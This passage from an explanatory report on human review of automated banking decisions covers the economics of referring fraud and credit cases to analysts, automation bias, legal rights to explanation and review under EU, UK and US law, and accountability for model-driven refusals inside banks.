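Reviewers also tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy changes as work accumulates. In that case, a referral can make the next review less reliable, an effect the €4 doesn't include.

### Reviewers who repeat the model's errors

The accuracy figure in the referral rule has to be the analyst's accuracy on referred cases. An analyst who is right on 93% of ordinary payments and 60% of the referred tenth averages about 90% in a general test, but none of his reviews is worth paying for according to the table. Accuracy can easily be lower on referred cases when the analyst and the model use the same data, because the same payments tend to be hard for both.

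Analysts' accuracy also varies with the type of fraud. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that analysts stop 85% of payments made by account thieves but only 55% of scams, in which a swindler talks the customer into paying, and that they refuse 3% of genuine payments. With those rates and the costs in the invented example, review is worth the cost when the chance of account theft is between about 1.4% and 19%, but for scams the range is only 2.1% to 7.7%. If a payment has a 15% chance of being a scam, the bank should therefore block it without asking an analyst.

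A different problem arises when the reviewer has to combine the model's recommendation with his own opinion. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse what happens when he treats the two as independent although they rest partly on the same evidence. A loan officer may then count an applicant's short time in her job twice, once in his own opinion and once through the model's score.

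In their model, the effect of showing a person the AI's recommendation depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the overlap is low, the recommendation helps. If it is medium, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong one improves them. If it is high, showing the recommendation is never the best option, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide without them.

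A perfectly rational reviewer would never do worse with more information, so these results apply only to people who double-count it. The results still give a bank a reason to refer cases to its staff when they have soft information, such as a customer's plans to sell her business.

### Wrong scores and random checks

The arithmetic so far holds only if p is correct. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 3% of payments scored at 3% turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose the score is 1% when the true probability of fraud is 3%. Following its rule, the bank passes the payment at an expected cost of €12, when a review would have cost €7.14. Over 10,000 such payments, the expected extra cost is €48,600.

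*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow derived his result for known probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. In an extreme example, Zeimarani and colleagues added so much noise to their scores that many payments reached the maximum. The fixed rule then blocked all of these payments, including about 423,000 genuine ones in 20 simulated days. At the prices the researchers assumed, the fraud losses and wrongful blocks together cost nearly eight times the money the fraudsters were after, so doing nothing would have been cheaper.

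A bank can't find such errors by studying its referrals, because those come only from the middle band, and wrongly blocked payments, like wrongly declined loans, tend to stay hidden. So the bank has to check some cases at random outside the band, even though each check costs more than it saves. In the example, reviewing a payment at 1% costs €6.38, while passing it costs €4. Running 500 such checks a month to learn whether the 1% is accurate would cost an extra €1,190.

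The number of automatic approvals a bank needs to check depends on how low a fraud rate it wants to establish. If it finds no fraud in 149 chosen at random, it can be 95% confident that the fraud rate among all automatic approvals is below 2%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs to check 2,995 and find none.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses random audits to decide how much a bank may automate. The system may approve or block payments in a score range only if the audits support a low enough error rate there, and everything else stays with analysts. Deng simulated the audits on public fraud data. On one set of online payments, with results arriving after three days, the audit rate affected the total review workload like this:

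| Payments audited at random | Payments reviewed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

A bank that audits few cases lacks the evidence to automate, so its analysts handle more of the ordinary cases, but auditing many cases takes up the analysts' time too. The best audit rate differed between data sets, so 10% won't necessarily suit other banks.

Old audits are weaker evidence of today's error rate than new ones. Deng shows that past results, however many, cannot guarantee that rate unless the bank also assumes a limit on how fast fraud changes. On the online payments, the method automated 84% of decisions if the bank assumed no change, but only 5% if it allowed for the error rate rising by 0.05 percentage points a day, against a maximum of 2%. This assumption affected the result more than anything the analysts found. Deng found the historical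 data too sparse to estimate how fast fraud changes, so someone in the bank has to choose the assumption.

### Harms without an agreed price

The €20 cost assigned to blocking a genuine payment may cover a phone call and some annoyance, but not the harm to a customer who misses her rent. If the bank raises that cost to €100, the band for the 90% analyst moves from 1.7–24% to 3.8–66%. Most of the payments that the bank used to block automatically then go to a person, because a wrong block costs enough to justify a review.

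Nobody can say whether €100 is right, but the bank can try several amounts and see which decisions change. Zeimarani and colleagues did this with their assumed cost of a wrongful block, which was 50 reais plus 2% of the payment. When the scores were weak, the ranking of their rules depended on that cost. When the scores were good, the ranking stayed the same from half the cost to ten times it, so a bank in that position could choose a rule before settling the exact amount.

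A bank can also set a limit on errors instead of a price. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method that automates as much work as possible while controlling the error rate among the answers the AI releases, and relies on expert evaluations to justify doing so. The bank then doesn't have to decide what a missed rent payment is worth, but the limit still implies a price. Given the other figures in the example, a bank that passes every payment with a fraud risk below 2% and refers those just above is acting as if a missed fraud cost about €331. If it moves the line to 5%, the implied cost falls to about €131.

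A limit on the number of errors also counts a €10 fraud the same as a €5,000 one. Among the automatically approved card payments that Deng studied, fraud's share was about three times as large by value as by number of payments.

### Why a better system can get a worse review

We have so far assumed that the analyst's accuracy is fixed. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that it depends on the system, because an analyst who trusts the system has less reason to read the file.

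In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. The system gives a signal, and the recruiter can either follow it or make an effort at a personal cost C, which is between 0 and ½. Effort always leads to the right answer, and a right answer is worth 1. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the chance of a mistake is too small to justify the effort. This is Chow's rule again, but here the recruiter uses it to decide whether to make the effort.

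Suppose C is 0.2. If a system is right 75% of the time, following it blindly means a 25% risk of error, so the recruiter reads every file and gets every answer right. If a better system is right 85% of the time, the risk is only 15%, so he stops reading and gets 15% of his answers wrong. His accuracy is therefore highest when the system is either perfect or weak enough that he reads every file.

This result looks stronger than it is because effort never fails in the model, so underrating the system can only help. A real analyst who reads every file may still do worse than good software.

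In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or over 99% of the time, and knew which of the three they had. The main analysis left out the first 12 applications, as practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

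| | No AI | 75% system | 85% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |

The difference in time is clear and fits the theory. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The group with the weaker system scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, a borderline significant difference (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

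The time figures also don't explain why recruiters with the 85% system were right only about 74% of the time. Inattention can't account for that gap, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have scored some ten points higher. The recruiters lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching bad advice. The experiment is decent evidence that people spend less time checking a system they believe is better, but it gives a bank little reason to buy a worse one. It would be cheaper to try a simplified risk signal that leaves loan staff some reason to open the file.

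### What has to be measured

At the costs in the fraud example, a review is worthwhile only if the analyst is right on more than 60.5% of referred payments. A bank can calculate this threshold exactly, but it can't work out from theory whether its own analysts exceed it.

A firm can't rely on a general formula to combine the model's opinion with the reviewer's. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn several probability estimates, from people or systems, into one yes or no. It proves that a rule that is never less accurate than its weakest source, in any setting, must essentially always follow the same source. To do better than that safely, a firm needs data on how its own model and reviewers err.

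Researchers mostly lack such data too. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud data set made for studying deferral, explains that large collections of human decisions are unavailable and expensive to produce, so researchers use small samples or invented reviewers. FiFAR itself uses synthetic analysts, as do Alves and colleagues, and Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. These tests can show that a method works if reviewers behave as the researchers assumed.

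A bank is better placed to measure its reviewers' accuracy because it employs them. It can plant test cases in the ordinary queue, as the EDPS checklist suggests, but it needs enough of them. An analyst who gets 35 out of 50 right has scored 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so his true accuracy may still be below 60.5%. If he gets 140 out of 200 right, the margin is about 6 points and his true accuracy is very probably above 60.5%. He shouldn't know which payments are tests, or the bank will measure his accuracy when he is being especially careful.

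## What the law gives customers when AI helps decide

A bank must offer to review a refused loan if the applicant has a legal right to a review, even if the bank calculates that the review would cost more than it saves. In the EU and the UK, that right depends on how much of the decision a person actually made. Under US federal law, applicants can demand the reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision, but they have no right to have a person review it.

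### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU treated this right as a prohibition, so a bank can break the rule even if no customer complains.

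There are three exceptions. A firm may decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer give their point of view, contest the decision and have a person at the firm intervene.

A bank therefore has two lawful ways to refuse a loan. A loan officer can take a real part in each refusal, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply. Or the software can refuse alone under one of the exceptions, and an officer reviews the file if the applicant asks. Nobody has to see the file before an automatic refusal takes effect, so the later review is an appeal, not a checkpoint. Article 22 doesn't always require a human in the loop, though people often think it does.

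Reviewing refusals only when customers appeal takes much less time than reviewing them all. If a bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing every refusal takes 250 hours. If 5% of those applicants ask for a review, the work takes 12.5 hours. But appeals only correct errors that customers suspect, and an applicant usually doesn't know that the software misread their payslip.

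The article covers approvals as well as refusals. An automatic loan approval creates a contract, which is a legal effect, although customers rarely contest approvals. Blocked payments are harder to classify. A single failed card payment at a supermarket is an annoyance, but an account that is still frozen when rent is due probably affects the customer significantly.

Lawyers also disagree about when automation is "necessary" for a contract, since a person could nearly always have made the decision instead. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, automation isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let firms use the contract exception even where a person could have decided. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for abandoning a prohibition with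 limited exceptions.

That proposal is not law. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they would next negotiate with the other EU institutions. Banks have to follow the existing article until those talks produce a new law.

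### When the score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency that produced the score. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

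The Court rejected that defence and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a low score, so the score already affected the applicant significantly.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in the applicant's right to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

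#### How this moves the checkpoint

Suppose the bank in the car-loan example buys its scores from an agency, and a loan officer decides every application. In a month, 10,000 people apply, with these invented results:

| Agency score | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the bank's cut-off | 9,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Below the cut-off | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |

An applicant with a low score has a 97% chance of refusal, much like the pattern in the SCHUFA case, so the score has settled the matter before the officer signs. This weakens the argument the bank could make that its officers think for themselves because their decisions match the score in only 8,170 of the 10,000 cases, or about 82%.

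The legal checkpoint therefore moves to the agency, which needs one of the three exceptions before it may produce the score. If it relies on the contract exception or on consent, it must also provide a person who can reconsider the score. Hiring more loan officers at the bank doesn't change these requirements if the officers still refuse 97% of low scorers.

The bank can reduce the score's influence by giving officers information that the score lacks, such as a recent job change, and letting them approve loans based on it. If they approved 300 of the 1,000 low scorers, the agency could argue much more convincingly that its score doesn't determine the result. The Court set no percentage, so a bank between those figures can't be sure how the ruling applies to it.

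The judgment is less clear about a bank that computes its own scores. The Court was worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved. Here there are only two, and the applicant can demand an explanation from the bank, which has the model. The bank still can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer confirm whatever the model recommends, because the decision is then still effectively automated.

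### The explanation a customer can demand

A refused applicant can use the GDPR's right of access to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what that phrase means in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, in which a mobile phone operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The contract would have cost €10 a month, so the case is as relevant to shops that sell on instalments as to mortgage lenders.

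The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) suggested that a firm might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Helbing, a German IT lawyer, adds in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the explanation must fit the individual case and let the customer check that the data are accurate.

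For a car loan that the software refused, a good explanation might read like this:

> We estimated an 11% chance that you would not repay. The estimate used your income, your other debts and the three months you have spent in your job. If you had been in the job for a year and everything else were unchanged, the estimate would have been 8%, and a loan officer would have decided your application.

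If an applicant has in fact been in her job for three years, she now knows what to challenge. To write such a letter, the bank must be able to rerun the same version of the model with one input changed, perhaps months later. It therefore has to keep the inputs and the old model as well as the score.

A language model can draft a fluent letter from the application form alone, giving sensible reasons that had no effect on the score. Such a letter would not meet the Court's standard, which concerns the procedure the firm actually applied. Changing one input at a time can also mislead. If time in the job and income usually rise together, changing only one may be a poor guide to what would happen to a real applicant a year later.

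Credit agencies often refuse to explain because they regard the method as a trade secret. They may still raise that objection, but they have to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically deny customers access to trade secrets.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. In the loan process mapped earlier, the credit model is therefore high-risk but the fraud screen is not. A wrong result from either can leave a customer without money.

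The maker of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current wording, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
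- stop the system safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a bank has some room to argue about how much oversight a small loan needs. A bank that builds its own credit model has the duties of both maker and user.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of those who use high-risk AI systems. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. It must keep the system's logs with the records that financial law already requires, while other users must keep them for at least six months. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial law counts as meeting its duty to monitor the system.

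The EU AI Act's oversight rules do not give a loan applicant the right to have a person decide her case. A bank may comply by having an employee monitor its lending system with the power to override or halt it, even if the system refuses most applicants without anyone opening their files. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but it does not require a similar check on every loan refusal.

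Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant a separate right to an explanation. If a bank bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision seriously affects her, she can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. If an officer refuses her application after a real review, she can't use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but she can still ask how the score influenced him.

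#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published in the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. The amendment kept the right to an explanation in Article 86 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right has little practical use before December 2027.

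Older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. If a bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. A bank that launches the same kind of model in January 2028 has to comply from the first day. Two applicants with identical finances could then have different rights because their banks started using their models a few months apart.

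A lot depends on what counts as a significant change. Updating a model's weights once a year with new repayment data looks like maintenance, while replacing a simple scorecard with a neural network looks like a redesign. Adding two new data sources is somewhere in between. Banks have an incentive to describe their updates as maintenance, and supervisors will have to decide when to accept that description.

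The delay doesn't affect the GDPR. An applicant whom a bank's software refuses today can already ask for a person and an explanation.

### The UK starts from permission

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the part on automated decisions. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. They generally allow a firm to make significant decisions by software alone, which the old rules generally prohibited, provided the firm follows the safeguards. The firm no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

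The firm must tell the customer about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British bank could therefore refuse every applicant above 10% automatically and meet its duties by sending a clear letter and running a working appeal desk. In Germany, the same design would be open to dispute over whether the automated decision was necessary.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which includes credit scoring. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, but the bank whose officers refuse 97% of low scorers would still need to explain how their involvement was meaningful under the Act.

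The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, described meaningful review in its 2023 guidance on AI, which predates the new Act. The reviewer has to take an active part, not just a token one, and needs the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. He also has to weigh it against all the available data and any other relevant factors. An officer who sees only a score and a button can't do that, even if his job description allows it.

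### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

In the US, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. "Time in current job too short" would be acceptable if that was a principal reason, but it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the bank followed its internal policy.

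The official commentary on Regulation B deals with systems that combine a score and a person, and it fits the car-loan example closely:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score alone led to refusal | the factors in the score |
| The application passed the scoring stage, then an officer refused it | the factors the officer reviewed |
| The score fell in a grey band, then an officer refused | both |

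A bank that refers everyone scored between 4% and 10% to an officer must therefore record the officer's reasons as well as the reasons for the model's score. If the officer writes only "agree with system", the bank can't give the customer the reasons the law requires.

The lender has to disclose the real reasons even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that lenders are not exempt when their algorithm is too complex to explain. In a second circular in 2023, it warned them not to tick the nearest reason on the government's sample form if it wasn't the true one. The circulars only interpret the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B and would remain even if the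 Bureau withdrew them both.

The US applicant gets a prompt and specific answer, often with less effort than an EU applicant needs, but Regulation B doesn't entitle her to a second look by a person. If the refusal relied on a credit report, another federal law lets her get a free copy and dispute errors in it. That helps if the report contains someone else's unpaid bill, but not if the data are correct and the model's assessment of them is poor.

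#### California's definition of a human decision

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision technology, and firms already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to significant decisions, including those about loans and instalment plans, in which software replaces or substantially replaces a person. The firm must notify customers beforehand, explain the software's logic on request and let customers opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if customers can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

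These rules will affect banks less than their wording suggests, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the main federal financial privacy law. That information includes most of what a bank knows about a loan applicant.

The definition of human involvement is still worth borrowing. It requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output and use it to decide, to analyse it together with other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. A bank can test each requirement by having someone sit beside a loan officer for an afternoon.

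### Prices in shops

Customers have fewer rights over prices. Under a New York law in force since November 2025, many sellers must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" next to any price set that way. A shop needs the warning if its app charges one mother more for nappies because her purchases show that she never compares prices, but not if its software cuts the price of strawberries for everybody at six o'clock.

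The customer can't demand human involvement or find out which data raised the price, though she can shop elsewhere. The law creates a checkpoint inside the shop, because somebody has to know which prices use personal data before the shop can label them. EU consumer law similarly requires traders selling online to disclose when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price.

Since January 2026, California's competition law has restricted the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also bars firms from coercing others into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends. A shop manager's power to reject the software's price is useful evidence that the shop sets its own prices, but only if head office lets the manager use that power.

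### The rights compared

The table leaves out special rules for sensitive data. Rules on whether an investment suits a client work differently and belong with investment advice.

| Regime | Trigger | Right to a person | Right to reasons | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Yes, on request, if the firm relies on contract or consent | Yes: which data the firm used, and how | Yes, under the same two exceptions |
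| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Decision based on a high-risk system, such as credit scoring | No, but the firm must assign competent overseers | Yes: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to a supervisory authority |
| UK rules of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, on request | Information about the decision | Yes |
| US federal credit law | Refusal of credit by a person or a system | No | Yes: specific principal reasons | Only errors in a credit report |
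| California | Significant decision in which software replaces a person | Through an opt-out or an appeal | Yes: the logic and the outcome | Yes, if the firm offers the appeal |
| New York pricing law | Price set with personal data | No | A fixed warning | No |

The GDPR and UK rules on automated decisions do not apply when an officer refuses an applicant after a careful review, so they leave her with less protection than someone refused automatically. In the US, she gets reasons for the refusal just as other refused applicants do.

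### The token reviewer

A bank can avoid rules that apply only to "solely automated" decisions by paying someone to click "confirm". This reviewer costs money and delays the customer without correcting any mistakes. The customer may even be worse off than under full automation, because she loses the right to a proper appeal.

Regulators say that such a person doesn't count. DLA Piper notes that the EU's data protection authorities have consistently asked for someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome, and the British and Californian tests are close to theirs. The EDPS checklist turns this requirement into questions an auditor can answer from records. Besides the planted errors and workload limits described earlier, it covers scenario-based training, escalation procedures, appeal channels and root-cause analysis after a failure. Banks don't have to complete it, but a bank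 that can't answer its questions will struggle to show a regulator that its reviews are real.

The reply works well against a reviewer who lacks the power or the information to disagree, but less well against one who has both and still agrees out of habit. His contract gives him authority, his training certificate is on file and the applicant's documents are on his screen, so the habit shows only in his decisions. The SCHUFA ruling helps here, because a 97% refusal rate among low scorers is evidence of strong reliance even if the files show that he had the power to disagree.

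That evidence has the same flaw as a low override rate, since it may only mean that the score is excellent. A bank might encourage its officers to approve a few low scorers each week so that the officers appear independent. This would improve the bank's legal position but make its decisions worse. Cases with known answers would settle the matter, but the laws described here don't expressly require banks to collect them.

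Appeals provide some of that information at no extra cost. DLA Piper argues that when appeals repeatedly succeed, the firm should fix the system as well as the individual decisions. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 refused applicants asked for a review. If 20 win, the bank has to give those 20 a fresh decision. People who appeal are probably more likely than others to have been wronged, so the bank can't assume that 40% of all its refusals were mistakes. But even if only 4% of the 950 who didn't ask for a review were wrongly refused, another 38 people should have had their loans.

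## Who in the firm answers for the decision

The laws on credit decisions mostly bind the bank as a company. They can require it to give reasons or provide a reviewer, but they seldom specify which employee has to answer for a wrong refusal. Banks decide that themselves, under varying pressure from regulators.

### From the loan desk to the board

Large banks usually sort this work into "three lines of defence". The first line runs the business. It includes the head of consumer credit, who sets lending policy and is the accountable owner of refusals, meaning the named person who answers for that decision point and its results. It usually also includes the model's owner, often the head of data science. The second line is risk staff who test and challenge the first line's work and don't report to anyone in it. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two do their jobs. Senior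 managers provide the staff and money, and the board sets the overall limits on risk and holds senior managers to account.

The model's owner answers for whether the model does what its makers designed it to do, while the decision's owner answers for using it on these customers, with these cut-offs. A model built for car loans may work very well and still refuse the wrong applicants if the bank starts using it for small-business loans. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise states that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

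The guidance also describes what the second line needs for "effective challenge", its term for critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation. Banks can hire experts and give them a separate reporting line, but standing is harder to arrange. A junior tester with both expertise and independence may correctly object to a new credit model three days before launch and still be overruled.

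Internal audit judges whether the bank's process for managing models is rigorous and whether staff follow it. According to the Federal Reserve, auditors generally shouldn't repeat the model testing. If they approved models themselves, they would later have to audit their own approvals.

### One refused loan, four separate jobs

When people say someone is "responsible" for a decision, they can mean that she reviewed it, could have overruled it, answers for it, or bears the loss if it goes wrong. An invented case shows how these meanings can apply to different people.

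A nurse applies for €15,000 to buy a car. She has worked at the same hospital for nine years but signed a new contract there in May. The latest version of the bank's credit model counts time in a job from the last contract, so it treats her as a newcomer and puts her chance of default at 12% instead of 5%. The bank refuses her. She borrows from the car dealer at 13% interest instead of the bank's 7%, which costs her about €2,070 more over four years.

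A loan officer did the review. Suppose he did it well and noticed the nine years on her payslip. This bank has recently limited its officers' powers, so only a senior credit manager can approve a loan above €10,000 for anyone scored over 10%. To get the loan approved, the officer would have had to write a memo and wait two days for a reply, with 40 other files in his queue. He signed the refusal even though he knew it was wrong, and the senior credit manager never opened the file.

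The head of consumer credit did not see the refusal either, but answers for it. That is fair because they chose the limit on officers' powers, decided how many officers to employ and agreed to use the new version of the model. The head of data science answers separately for releasing a version that misreads contracts. In the RACI matrix described earlier, these two responsibilities are separate rows, each with one A.

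The nurse is harmed first. If she complains and wins, the bank has to compensate her and has also lost the interest on a good loan. If the compensation comes out of a central legal budget, neither department head will notice the cost. Charging it to the consumer credit budget would at least show the cost to the person who can change the policy. Insurance may not help much. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in how standard insurance policies cover harm from generative AI.

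The officer pays nothing under this arrangement, but he signed the refusal, so investigators in a hurry may well look no further than him. If the bank disciplines him and leaves the limit in place, officers will sign more carefully, but the bank will keep making the same wrong refusals.

#### If the bank bought the model

If the faulty model came from a software company, the officer still reviews, the senior credit manager can still overrule, and the head of consumer credit still answers for the refusal. But nobody at the bank can repair the model or, perhaps, fully understand how it works. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold the code, data or method, and holds that the principles of model risk management still apply. It describes validating the product, using the bank's own staff or outside experts, and comparing its results with what later happened to customers.

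| | Model built by the bank | Model bought from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the refusal | Loan officer | Loan officer |
| Can overrule it | Senior credit manager | Senior credit manager |
| Answers for the refusal | Head of consumer credit | Head of consumer credit |
| Answers inside the bank for the model | Head of data science | A named employee who approved it for use |
| Can repair the model | Data science team | Vendor |
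| Pays for the harm | Applicant, then the bank | Applicant, then the bank, with whatever the contract recovers from the vendor |

Banks are most likely to leave the fourth row empty. If the purchasing department signed the contract and the vendor did the testing, the bank may have no employee who decided that the model was good enough.

The contract determines how much of the cost the bank can pass on to the vendor. If the same fault costs 900 applicants €2,070 each, the total harm is about €1.86 million. A contract that limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of €200,000 would cover at most 11% of that. Terms that give the bank access to test results, notice before each new version and the right to go back to the old one may protect it more.

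### The US guidance of April 2026

US banks had managed their models under the same guidance since 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a shorter and looser text. The OCC published the new text as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, a chapter of the OCC's handbook for examiners, and 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

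The new text mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which should put most effort into their most "material" models. Materiality depends on a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's business decisions rest on its output. A credit model used on every consumer loan would be material by any reading. But exposure measures the model's importance to the bank, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. That portfolio doesn't include the nurse's €2,070, because she never became a borrower.

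The definition of a model covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" with no such theory behind them. The software that estimated a 12% chance of default is plainly a model. The table that turns anything over 10% into a refusal could arguably fall outside the definition, although lowering its cut-off from 10% to 8% might lead to more refusals than a year of changes to the model. The staff who check models may never look at the cut-off, so the head of consumer credit needs to be explicitly responsible for it.

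Generative AI and AI agents are out of scope because they are, according to a footnote, "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general risk management must still cover these tools, so their use remains subject to supervision. The American Banker article criticises the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves. Both points are right, and the gap matters more as banks give these tools more important work. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC expected in a report the following month that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

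The new guidance is less specific than the old about who answers for the decision. The 2011 guidance, in the version published by the FDIC (2024), listed oversight by the board and senior management among the controls. The consultancy Patomak found in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the agencies had dropped the explicit expectations of boards, the yearly review of models and the term "Model Owner". The new text keeps only a general preference for clear roles and well-defined accountability, with a warning about conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who test them.

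A bank can ignore even that without criticism from its supervisor, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices. No US supervisor therefore requires the nurse's bank to have a "model owner", but if the bank gave 900 people false reasons for refusal, examiners would want to know who had approved the model.

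### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners. The framework concentrates on generative AI and agents and leaves ordinary statistical models to the April guidance. It groups sixteen components under six "pillars". The last column below applies each pillar to an invented AI agent that handles car-loan applications.

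| Pillar | What an examiner considers | For the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | It may draft a refusal but not send one |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | A good applicant pays more elsewhere |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | An officer approves each refusal |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The head of consumer credit, by name |
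| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers | It can restore last month's version and reopen the affected files |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Officers catch most of the errors planted in their queue |

Banks may classify their uses of AI by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and "transfer of agency", which is how much power to act the bank has given the system. An agent that can send refusals has more of this power than one that drafts them, even if both run on the same language model.

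If a bank counts human oversight when it classifies an agent, it brings back the circularity in the risk grid discussed earlier. The bank should therefore rate the agent as if it acted without human oversight, and use that rating to choose its controls.

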